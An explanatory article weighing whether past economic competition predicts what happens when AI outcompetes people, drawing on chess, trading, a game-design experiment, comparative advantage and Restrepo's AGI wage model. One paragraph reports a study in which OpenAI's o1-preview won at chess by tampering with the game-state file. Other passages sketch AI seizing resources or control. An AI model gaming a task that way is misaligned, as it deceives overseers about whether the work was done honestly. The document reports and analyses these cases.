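# Does competition among people and firms predict what happens when AI systems are built to outcompete people?

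## The argument from past competition and what it would have to show

In economic competition, one person or firm outcompetes another by producing more cheaply or better and so winning the customers, jobs or resources the other depends on. This happens constantly in market economies, and the losers usually survive. When a firm loses its customers and closes, its owners lose their stake and its staff look for other work, but they all keep their legal rights, their votes and usually their homes. Some economists infer that competition with artificial intelligence (AI) will end in much the same way. Many researchers in AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, reply that competition among people is poor evidence about systems that do better than people at everything.

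No such system exists yet. By late 2026, AI matched or exceeded human performance in many domains, and developers were running thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in parallel on open problems in mathematics. But in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper on how AI may change firms, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) describe current models as fairly poor at coordinating and see no big effect on employment so far.

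The dispute is mostly about future AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organisation in nearly every domain. Definitions of AGI vary, however. Imas and colleagues use "minimal AGI" for AI that at least equals the average person but does not beat the best person at every task. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, reserves "AGI" for machines that perform every economically useful task more productively than people. The difference matters because the hopeful case is fairly easy to make if some people still beat AI at something, but it is harder to say what happens if nobody does.

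### What economists draw from the record

Farming is the standard example. Farms employed 41 per cent of the American workforce in 1900 and 2 per cent a century later (Wladawsky-Berger 2015, citing the labour economist David Autor). Unemployment did not rise nearly as much as farm employment fell, because later generations found work in factories and then in services. Autor (2015) explains in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that automation replaces labour in some tasks but complements it in others, and raises output in ways that increase the demand for workers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds lower costs and new industries as reasons. Artisans, farm workers and clerks lost particular jobs, while total employment and living standards rose over the long run. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, points out that some of today's occupations,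 such as dance therapist, did not exist in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

These figures alone would make a weak argument, since a trend can stop. The argument is stronger because economists explain the figures with a general principle, that there is no fixed "lump of labour" for workers to divide among themselves. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who rejects the comforting conclusion, states the principle fairly in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025). When a population grows, wages may dip briefly, but people then find new productive things to do, and labour keeps its value or even gains, as it does in dense cities. If adding millions of human workers does not impoverish existing workers, adding millions of artificial ones may not either.

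The objection that AI will be an alien kind of worker does not help much either. The economist Robin Hanson observes in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that most economic theory describes the abstract agents of game theory, who always make the best possible move, and so does not depend on human quirks. Hanson forecasts "lawful capitalism" with many competing suppliers of AI, and the economist Tyler Cowen praised this forecast as common sense in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk*.

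People still make this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) offers history as a guide to AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in a February 2026 speech that innovation creates winners and losers at first but leads in the longer run to broadly shared gains in living standards. He added that the result for workers depends on how long those gains take to arrive and on how society handles the transition. One of the speech's three scenarios was a "jobless boom" that would be disastrous for workers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Average living standards can also rise over the long run while many people are ruined along the way, and someone who loses a livelihood at fifty may not live to share in the gains.

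### Why the record may not carry over

The counterclaim is that all of this evidence comes from contests among parties with similar abilities and needs, under a shared law. Machines took part only as tools, as when farmers used tractors to compete with other farmers. These conditions each limited the harm that competition did. Because people have broadly similar abilities, a displaced farm hand could learn a factory job that no machine could then do. Rival workers also had to eat and pay rent, which limited how far they could undercut one another. And because everyone answered to the same courts and police, a stronger competitor could take a weaker one's customers but generally could not seize their property.

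AI may lack all three. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, contrasts earlier technological revolutions, which automated specific tasks within industries, with AI that could replace human cognitive work across nearly all domains. Byrnes goes further in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), arguing that AGI would amount to a new intelligent species, eventually faster, smarter, better coordinated and more numerous than people, and that it is a mistake to reason about it like an injection-moulding machine. Economics courses teach that trading beats isolation, but they spend less time on cases in which killing people and taking their property is more profitable than trading with them.

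Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, makes the same point with two precedents in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Horses did not keep their place once cars arrived, and Europeans did not find it most profitable to trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land. The American case does not fit neatly on either side of the argument, because it was a contest among human beings with the same needs and native abilities, and it still ended in dispossession. The parties had no law that bound them both. So similar ability cannot by itself be what protected the losers in ordinary markets, and a large gap in ability would not necessarily remove that protection.

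One can also accept that AI is a new kind of competitor without expecting the worst. Imas and colleagues name three differences from past technology: developers can copy an AI's expertise for the cost of the computing it uses, copies of one model have the same strengths and weaknesses, and AI agents can form organisations without people in them. Yet in their model, a team of people with complementary skills can outperform AI that is more capable than the average person. Anyone who predicts a bad outcome from these differences therefore still has to show which of the familiar protections each one removes.

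### What it means to build AI to outcompete people

This competition can occur without anyone bearing people ill will. Smith writes that AI engineers and investors choose projects by asking what people would pay to have done, and then try to get AI to do it. Since people already do most of the things that anyone pays for, this leads to a steady effort to do human work better or more cheaply. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, remarks that AI firms have openly predicted for years that their products will make large parts of humanity economically obsolete, although human labour has so far kept its value.

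Training and selection both push in this direction. Yudkowsky's example is o1, a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the reasoning behind its successful attempts. Training on hard problems taught o1 to notice errors, backtrack and try other approaches. Developers then choose among the systems they have trained. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered no one, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on.

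This argument is persuasive about skill and persistence, but less so about what a system will use them for, because customers also pay for obedience. Hanson emphasises that the organisations that supply AI and the customers who use it suffer most of the harm when it misbehaves, so they have good reason to test it and reject systems that do not do as they are told. Commercial selection should therefore produce AI that does valuable work well and behaves acceptably wherever buyers can check. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how it will behave where buyers cannot check, which this reasoning does not settle.

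### Three outcomes and two kinds of AI

People may lose their paid work, they may lose their property and lives, and they may lose control of the institutions that govern them. Writers on both sides shift between these losses, although one can happen without another. Retired people, for example, have no wages and live on property and pensions. A population could live comfortably on its investments while AI systems made the important decisions. Hanson discusses this possibility and treats it as a different worry from mass poverty or violent seizure. People could also have work and still be unable to live on it. Susskind argues that some tasks would remain for people even if machines were better at all of them, but adds that no economic law ensures those tasks would pay enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same distinction and notes that people still keep horses for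 entertainment, but far fewer than before.

The historical record has much more evidence about some of these outcomes than others. It has plenty on employment and wages. On property and survival, the record is reassuring within countries that had working courts and grim in the history of conquest. It has almost no evidence about machines controlling institutions, because earlier machines such as looms and tractors did not run them. The figures on farm workers and clerks, even if all are correct, are therefore good evidence about jobs but hardly any evidence about who will be in charge.

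The outcome also depends on whose aims the AI serves. Smith states explicitly that the case for continued jobs assumes that people own the AI and receive the profits, and he lists among the remaining worries that AI might one day demand ownership of its own means of production. AI could instead act on its own aims, either because people deliberately grant it independence or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment is already observable on a small scale. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu as finding it "obvious" that current models do things misaligned with human objectives. Acemoglu then asks which humans' objectives are meant, which is a fair question because AI that faithfully serves a handful of owners may still be bad for everyone else.

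Who owns capital affects whose wants the economy serves. In a human economy, firms chase profit, but the profit goes to people, who spend it on what they want. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, points out that this stops being true if AI systems own capital and have goals. Their spending would then count as consumption, and output could grow very fast with little of it being useful to people. The table shows how people might suffer each loss in either situation.

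| What people could lose | If people own and direct the AI | If the AI acts on aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | Employers choose AI wherever it costs less than a living wage | AI systems do the work themselves and want little that people can sell |
| Property and lives | Owners of AI outbid others for energy and land, or use AI to seize power | AI systems outbid people, or take what they want by force or fraud |
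| Control of institutions | A few owners dominate, or officials hand over decisions for convenience | AI systems hold the wealth and the key positions |

### Testing the analogy by its conditions

We can assess whether a familiar outcome will recur with AI by identifying the mechanism that produced it, listing the conditions that mechanism needs, and checking whether each holds for AI. An example that Smith borrows from economics textbooks shows how this works. Marc is a venture capitalist who is better than his secretary at both typing and making deals. He still employs the secretary, even though he has an absolute advantage in both tasks, meaning that he can do either with fewer resources.

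Suppose an hour of Marc's deal-making is worth $1,000, and he could type the day's letters in one hour. His secretary needs two hours, at $30 an hour. If Marc types the letters, he gives up $1,000 to save $60. The $1,000 is his opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same time or resources. The secretary gives up far less by typing, and so has a comparative advantage in it. A producer has a comparative advantage in something when they can produce it at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even if the other is better at it in absolute terms. The gain comes from each person specialising.

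But this argument works only if Marc's hours are scarce, the pay covers the secretary's living costs, and Marc has to pay for the typing instead of compelling it. An ordinary office meets all three conditions, so they are easy to overlook. Now suppose that a firm can run as many copies of Marc as it likes for $20 an hour each. A copy finishes the letters for $20, and the secretary can match that price only by working for $10 an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, but the secretary may no longer be able to live on the pay. Whether firms can copy AI workers this freely depends on compute, the computing capacity that AI systems run on. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* takes the hopeful view that compute is the binding constraint for AI, as time is for people. If compute stays scarce enough, the secretary can still find work that pays enough to live on, as when Marc's hours were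 limited.

A failed condition removes only one reason for expecting the old outcome. The secretary might keep the job because clients like dealing with a person, or lose it and live on savings. Pessimistic precedents also depend on conditions. Horses lost their work and then, in large numbers, their lives, but they could not own shares or vote. The comparison applies to people only to the extent that they will also lack property and political power. It is far from obvious that they will lack political power, but the assumption about property is uncomfortably close to the truth. Hanson places almost everyone alive today outside the group that owns AI or the hardware, energy, patents and land it runs on, and warns that if AI took over the economy suddenly, most people might starve unless they received enough charity. He would prefer that people buy insurance in advance that would pay out from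 a worldwide portfolio of those assets if AI suddenly took most jobs.

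## Contests with fixed rules: chess, financial trading and an experimental market

In farming, people used machines to compete with other people. In a few small domains, machines themselves have been the competitors, so we can see directly what happened to the people they beat. The longest record of this comes from chess.

### Chess after people lost

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. People still drew three matches against programs on ordinary commercial computers in 2002 and 2003, but desktop programs won decisively in 2005 and 2006. The last of these victories was over the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and nobody has staged a major match since. The chess program Stockfish now has a rating of about 3,650, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history,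 according to Jacobs in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. A player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in a hundred games, although the ratings of programs and people are only roughly comparable.

Kasparov responded to defeat by having people and engines play as partners. From 2005 to 2008, online "freestyle" tournaments let entrants use any mixture of people and programs, and the mixed teams became known as centaurs. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), they outperformed both the best people and the best engines of the time. A team of amateurs won the first event ahead of grandmasters. The example spread well beyond chess, and Tyler Cowen used it in his 2013 book *Average Is Over* as a model of how people might work alongside machines.

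The end of the centaurs' advantage is hard to date exactly, and the advantage may never have been large. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to grade play from 2005 to 2008. Centaurs produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with that engine's choices, but slightly fewer than half of the performances with the smallest average error. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, tournament director Nickel (2014) reported that centaurs still led unaided engines by 53.5 points to 42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds. Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with the white pieces, which move first, and Nickel concluded that their advantage almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening. By then, people were contributing mainly preparation. In a 2017 freestyle event, an engine finished first and the best centaur third.

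Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, distinguish between an engine helping a person and a person helping an engine. The engine helps if the two together do better than the person alone, but the person helps only if the two together also do better than the engine alone. An employer who can already buy the engine cares about the second comparison, and most evidence that "AI makes workers better" concerns the first. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people with AI did better than people alone on average, but no better than whichever of the person or the AI was stronger alone.

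When an engine is far stronger than its human partner, the person is more likely to spoil its choices than to improve them. In July 2014, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky and a 2008 engine called Rybka played four games against Stockfish and lost three. In the second game, tired after a long defence, he quickly played a pawn move that Rybka briefly preferred, and lost a position he thought he could have held. But in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, Naroditsky (2014) also describes drawing the last game after overruling Rybka to play the opening he knew best. Stockfish then closed the centre, which pleased him because engines generally handled such positions imperfectly. Since Rybka was about 240 rating points weaker than Stockfish, the match shows only that a grandmaster could not make up that gap, not whether he would have made Stockfish itself play worse.

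Correspondence chess gives players days for each move and lets them use engines, so human ideas should have survived longest there. Jon Edwards won its 32nd world championship and credited plans that were "computer checked but human inspired and directed", as Edwards (2023) wrote in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*. But he had only two more wins than losses, and one win came from a clerical error. According to Edwards in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, strong events now regularly finish without a single decisive game because of engines built on neural networks. In those events, a player with better ideas scores no higher than the others.

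The centaur years can also be read more hopefully, as a time when people lost one role and gained another. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments up to 2017. In ordinary chess, a rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur chess this effect almost disappeared, and results depended instead on skill at selecting, tuning and supervising engines. That skill had little to do with being good at chess and sometimes went with being worse at it. Draws made up 39 per cent of ordinary games, 54 per cent of centaur games and 77 per cent of engine-only games.

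Programs later took over the human's role in centaur chess too. Much of that role was deciding which engine to trust when several disagreed. Engines became so strong that this no longer helped, and when more varied engines made the choice worthwhile again, Google DeepMind had a program make it, as Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) notes. In *Modeling the Centaur*, researchers paired an engine with a program that imitates human play, and trained a network without chess expertise to choose between them. The network chose better than a chess expert did. Human-style moves may therefore still improve an engine's play, but no person has to supply or select them.

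Professional players still earn a living because organisers keep engines out and audiences want to watch people. In November 2018 the chess public followed Carlsen's title match in London while much stronger engines played one another online, as Wilkenfeld noted. In a 2025 exhibition game, 143,000 people reportedly voted on the moves against Carlsen (The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World*, 2025). Such demand protects people only where customers are paying for the person, so someone whose job was to find the best move for a client would have lost it years ago. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) also found that early chess computers raised the standard of players who lacked human training partners, though these players did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes.

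### Trading floors

Floor traders were in that weaker position. Their job was to find a buyer or seller quickly at a good price, and few customers cared who did it. Nanette Byrnes reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Goldman Sachs had 600 share traders on its main New York desk in 2000 and two by 2017, when about 200 computer engineers supported the programs that had taken over. The exchange operator CME closed most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York in July 2015, by which time they handled about 1 per cent of its futures volume.

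*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used the New York Stock Exchange's move to automated price quotes in 2003 to isolate the effect of trading by computer. Computer trading benefited customers by narrowing the spread on large companies' shares. The spread is the gap between the buying and selling price, which an investor pays to trade.

Trading remained profitable, however, as the machines competed with each other. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied brief price gaps between two investments that track the same American share index. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, yet the profit from catching one hardly changed. Firms had to spend more and more on speed to earn the same profit. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later estimated that races to trade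 first cost investors about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Six firms won most of the races they observed in London.

People own all of these firms and receive the profits. The episode is therefore decent evidence about what happens when people own the machines: one occupation shrinks within about fifteen years, customers pay less, and a small group of owners makes a lot of money. It can't show what happens when machines keep the profits, because that has never happened.

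### An experimental market for computer games

Many people expect humans to keep their advantage over AI longer in taste than in calculation or speed. Even if AI does the routine work, people may know better what other people will like, or customers may prefer things that a person helped make. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested both ideas with real payments. They ran three preregistered studies, with plans recorded in advance, involving 1,025 American participants and more than 1,600 computer games.

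In Study 1, 296 people each designed three games. They started with a plain black-and-white game, similar to Tetris or Pong, and had three rounds of messages to tell an AI coding agent how to improve it, testing the result between rounds. For the competing games, a language model received one standard request to make the same basic game more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote one paragraph of instructions for the same coding agent and could not test or revise anything. Study 2 repeated the design task with 180 professionals from creative industries, and Study 3 recruited 549 people only as consumers.

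Consumers tried each game and stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it instead of the basic version for at least a minute. A computer then drew a random price, and they bought the game at that price if it was below their maximum, so they had no reason to misstate that maximum. Designers received their consumer's stated maximum as a bonus.

In Study 1, consumers would pay an average of $0.47 for games that the AI designed alone and $0.37 for games that people designed with the coding agent. Consumers also valued the professionals' games less than the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely consumers' valuations vary). In Study 3, consumers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative than those of professionals or amateurs. Conlon and Schwardmann found no group of human-designed games that was better than all of the AI's, even though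 hundreds of people designed the human games and one model answering one request designed the AI's. They suspect that the AI gained from the number of its ideas. Its instructions averaged 235 words, compared with 89 per game for professionals and 60 for amateurs.

The people who lost also had an AI to write their code, so this was again a contest between human-AI teams and AI alone. They had expected to win, with amateurs predicting that the AI's game would sell for 9 cents less than their own and professionals predicting 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. Workers who are this confident of beating AI have little reason to retrain in time.

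Telling consumers whether a human or an AI had designed a game made no clear difference. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when consumers did not know and 6.0 cents when they did. Consumers who were not told could not distinguish AI-designed games from human-designed ones, and announcing that a human designer would receive the money did not help the human designers. In Study 1, the lead fell from 11.8 cents to 7.5 cents when consumers knew. That drop could easily be chance, but a small preference for human work remains possible.

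This looks like the opposite of chess, where people watch players who would lose to an engine. The difference is probably that a chess audience wants to see a contest between people, which an engine cannot provide however well it plays. Consumers in the experiment wanted to enjoy a stranger's game for a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that buyers who know the maker might show a preference for human work that a label does not bring out, and they are unsure whether their result extends to markets with stars, such as music and books. Even if it does not, those markets support few people. The experiment is discouraging for the creative work that employs many, because its customers mostly don't know who made it.

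The experiment was still small. Design took minutes, play lasted about a minute, no price exceeded a dollar, and the only product was a simple computer game. Only 51 of the 180 professionals worked in video games; the rest were graphic designers and content creators. A studio with its own tools and months to work might do better, but so might an AI that could test its work. The games also never competed for the same sale, because consumers valued each one against its basic version. A high offer for the AI's game took nothing from a human designer, so the experiment tested who made the better product without measuring how losing would affect a designer's income.

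### Why losing did little harm

People lost all of these contests, but the most any of them lost was a game, a bonus or, at worst, a job. One reason is that somebody outside each contest enforced its rules. In chess, an arbiter or a server rejects illegal moves. Exchanges and regulators police trading and can undo trades. After American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60 per cent away from those just before the fall. In the games market, the researchers controlled every payment.

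The loser also kept everything they had not staked. A beaten chess player loses rating points and perhaps a prize. A trading firm can lose far more, but the law limits its shareholders' losses to the value of their shares. This limit applied when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, and a rival took over the firm.

A chess engine, however strong, also cannot use its wins to change the rules of chess. People kept that power. As draws multiplied, the governing body of correspondence chess considered a new tiebreaker, and readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) debated a scoring system that gives 3–1 instead of 2–2 for a draw in which one side has more material. Trading fits this description less well, because successful firms lobby over market rules. Still, their owners and lawyers do the lobbying,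 and they answer to the same courts as everyone else.

Skill developed in a narrow domain can transfer to others fairly easily. Regan recalls in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that work on computer chess had a narrow goal but produced advances in several areas of computing, from search methods to running many processors at once. Krakowski and colleagues add an economic reason. An expert needs years to become good at something unrelated, whereas a firm can apply the same AI methods in many fields at little extra cost. Transfer has gone far enough that the models that beat the designers in the games experiment were general-purpose ones that people also use for office work and programming.

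Arbiters, exchanges and researchers kept losing harmless in these contests, but they do not follow a system into other domains. Even in chess, much depends on what the machine can access. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research (2025) told language models to beat a strong engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview often tried to win by tampering, for instance by overwriting the file that held the position. Nothing was at stake, and the researchers had left the file where the models could edit it. But an ordinary engine cannot do this because it can only output moves, and developers give AI agents much wider access so that they can do useful work.

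An economist can reasonably answer that ordinary markets have referees too. Courts enforce contracts, bankruptcy limits losses, and winning customers does not give a company the right to change the law. Whether those protections would hold against competitors more capable than the people enforcing them is a separate question about law and power. Contests in which the machine could not challenge the referee provide almost no evidence on that question.

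Even when the rules are perfectly enforced, people have more to lose as AI systems become better than them at more kinds of work. A floor trader who lost a career to a program in 2005 could look for other work that programs did badly. If the same system is also better at the next job and the one after that, the trader could lose all future earnings from work.

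## Trade between unequal producers when one kind can be copied

A person can be worse than a rival at every job and still find paid work. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one needs less labour to make every good. Yudkowsky explains this law in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, using two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns, but he thinks it would not protect people from superintelligence.

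In Freedonia, 10 hot dogs take 6 hours to make and 15 buns take 4. In Sylvania, 10 hot dogs take 10 hours and so do 15 buns. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonians work 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in all, while Sylvanians work 30 and 20, or 50 in all. With trade, Freedonians make 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, or 25 hours in all, and Sylvanians make 45 hot dogs and no buns in 45 hours. Freedonians then swap 30 buns for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, which gives each country everything it wanted. Freedonians save one hour and Sylvanians save five.

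Both countries gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. Making one hot dog takes a Freedonian as long as making 2.25 buns, but it takes a Sylvanian only as long as making 1.5. Both countries therefore benefit if each hot dog trades for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns, and the example uses 2.

The same numbers limit Sylvanian pay. A Sylvanian makes one hot dog an hour, and a Freedonian could make it in 36 minutes, so no Freedonian will give more than 36 minutes of work for an hour of a Sylvanian's. If Freedonian work sells for $20 an hour, a Sylvanian can earn at most $12. If somebody learns to copy Freedonians and the price of their work falls to $1 an hour, the Sylvanian's maximum falls to 60 cents. Trade still benefits both sides at that wage, but a Sylvanian may starve on it. Yudkowsky objects that the usual arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues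 to exist, whatever it earns.

### A limit on AI that does not bind people

Noah Smith's argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that humans will keep jobs depends on there being limits to how much AI can be copied. He imagines that one gigaflop of compute (a billion operations per second) can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it as a doctor would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000. The AI therefore does the engineering, and the human doctor keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much value in it as the AI would.

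Smith calls the necessary condition a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit on one kind of producer but not the other. Compute is such a constraint because AI needs chips and human brains do not, but energy is not one, since people need it too.

As with the $20 copies of Marc, the result changes if the hospital can rent a second gigaflop for $50. It can then use one gigaflop for engineering and the other to treat the patient, and a human doctor who does a fifth as much good per hour as the AI can charge no more than $10. Using AI as a doctor costs $2,000 only while nobody can add compute for less.

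Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of using it on minor tasks keeps rising. He suggests that if income per person reached $10 million, rich people would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. A reader commenting on the 2026 essay *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* replies that nobody has to choose between two tasks when they can double the number of AI systems and do both. Smith is right that compute will always have some price, but his conclusion also requires that price to stay high enough for people who compete with compute to live on what they earn.

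Smith first published his argument in 2024 and added a clarification when he reposted it in 2026. He now gives two examples of limits that would protect workers, a shortage of compute and restrictions on how much land and energy data centres may use, both of which amount to a limit on data centres. He writes that AI taking the land and energy people need is a greater economic danger than AI taking every job. He therefore favours laws to prevent this, though perhaps not the hard cap that the American senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. The argument is less reassuring than its title because good jobs may depend on laws that have not been passed.

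Even if the limit holds, the work that people do best could change quickly. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine and then, ten years later, becoming so valuable elsewhere that hospitals want human doctors again, by which time the medical schools would have declined.

### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) studies what happens to wages if, for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can do what a person does, and total compute, though finite at any moment, grows without limit. He does not assume that all work is worth automating. For example, an AI therapist good enough to make up for the missing human touch might need so much compute that a human remains the better choice.

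The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy must keep expanding bottleneck work to keep growing, because otherwise the price of that work would rise without limit. Restrepo's suggested examples are energy production, feeding people, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming enormously expensive. His examples include hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

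Restrepo proves that AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work. This seems to contradict Ricardo, because one might expect AI to specialise in some of that work and leave the rest to people. Suppose AI produced all the energy and people did all the policing. As compute grew, energy would become more plentiful while the amount of policing stayed the same. The shortage of policing would hold the economy back, and the price of policing would rise until it became profitable to use compute for it too. People might still be police officers, but they would work alongside AI that did the same job.

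Restrepo points out that Ricardo never showed that both sides must specialise completely. In Ricardo's original example at least one country does, but a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price. In the hot dog example, Freedonians already make 15 hot dogs of their own. If Freedonia were a thousand times larger, Sylvania could supply only a tiny share of its hot dogs, so the price of a hot dog would settle at 2.25 buns, the number Freedonians give up to make one themselves. An hour of Sylvanian work would then trade for 36 minutes of Freedonian work, the best rate Sylvanians could get. Restrepo's model sets wages the same way, so people earn the value of the compute that their work saves.

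Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, people and compute add to output separately. Leaving aside supplementary work that only people do, the model's formula is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Y* is output, *Q* is total compute, *H* is the compute that would be needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. A worker whom 50 units of compute could replace contributes as much as 50 more units would.

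This is a large change from the past two centuries, when machines made workers more valuable by complementing them. For example, suppose output were the square root of the product of machines and workers. Quadrupling the machines would then double the wage, because each worker would have more equipment to use. In Restrepo's formula, quadrupling the compute raises output but leaves the wage unchanged.

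Even in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated, pay can't rise above the cost of replacing people with compute, because employers would replace them at that point. Restrepo concludes that people still do these jobs because so many are available to do them that pay is below that cost.

### The labour share and the level of wages

In the model, compute grows without limit but the value of human work does not, so the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers) tends to zero. It can never exceed *H*/(*Q* + *H*). We can estimate this bound from Restrepo's very rough figures. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and puts the world's present computing capacity at 10²¹. The table assumes that there are eight billion people and that replacing each one takes as much compute as a human brain provides.

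| Total compute, in operations per second | Highest possible labour share, if a brain performs 10¹⁵ | Highest possible labour share, if a brain performs 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (Restrepo's figure for the present) | 99.99% | Over 99.9999% |
| 10³⁰ (a billion times more) | 0.0008% | 0.8% |

At the present level, the bound hardly limits anything, because the world's chips together match only a thousand to a million brains. Compute would reach the second level after about thirty doublings. Restrepo also cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴, at which the share would be too small to matter. Estimates of the brain's compute differ by a factor of a thousand, and an AI worker might need far more or far less compute than a brain. Even a large error would only change the date, as long as compute keeps growing.

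Wages can be high even when labour's share of output is tiny. If output per person rises from $80,000 to $8 million while pay per person rises from $45,000 to $60,000, the labour share falls from 56 per cent to under 1 per cent, but workers can buy more than before.

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high with AGI as without it. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much per head as they used to. If their work in the AI economy were worth less than that, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise output, so their work must be worth at least as much in the AI economy as it was before.

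This guarantee covers workers as a group, so some could lose a great deal while others gain. It also compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that workers may not gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They point to research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The objection is fair, because a zone where people work as they did before computers is a low standard for comparison.

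Restrepo finds that how wages change during automation depends on whether compute or better algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually, as employers start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate and workers move to others. If better algorithms are scarce, a worker's pay can drop as soon as someone works out how to automate the last task in that occupation.

All of this depends on a finite amount of compute being enough to automate every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines the case in which one essential physical task is impossible to automate. If physical work has a weight of 30 per cent in a standard production function, workers then keep 30 per cent of income however much compute there is. Smith describes a similar result from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages soar if only people can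 do a few remaining tasks and drop abruptly if machines take over the last one. But the task has to be impossible to automate, because if automating it only takes a very large amount of compute, there will eventually be enough. The task also has to be essential, so professional chess would not keep up workers' share of income, even though audiences want people to play it.

In these models, people and AI at least keep trading. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a bleaker result in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, where two parties trade only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Money spent on the other party's products returns only if that party buys something back, so the buyer ends up with less. Ricardo's countries would not meet this condition, since trade saves them only 4 and 10 per cent of their hours. The results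 differ because Cai and colleagues hold the benefit per dollar fixed. In an ordinary market, people who ran short of money would cut their prices until someone bought from them, so low pay is more likely than no trade.

### What compute will cost

Pay in Restrepo's model depends on the price of compute, and Byrnes has shown why economists find that price hard to predict. He asks what will happen to the price of chips, electricity and remotely operated robots once together they can do whatever an ambitious adult can. History supports three principles. Extra workers find new productive work, so capable labour keeps its value. Manufactured goods get cheaper as factories make more of them. The world economy grows by a few per cent a year.

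AGI would be labour that factories can make, so the first principle implies that it will stay expensive and the second that it will become cheap. If both hold, AGI keeps earning far more than it costs to build, and investors keep building it. Growth then rises far above 100 per cent a year, which contradicts the third principle. Byrnes concludes that nobody can consistently hold all three. He guesses that AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour to run at today's prices, and he doubts that people would stay in control long enough to see how the market settled.

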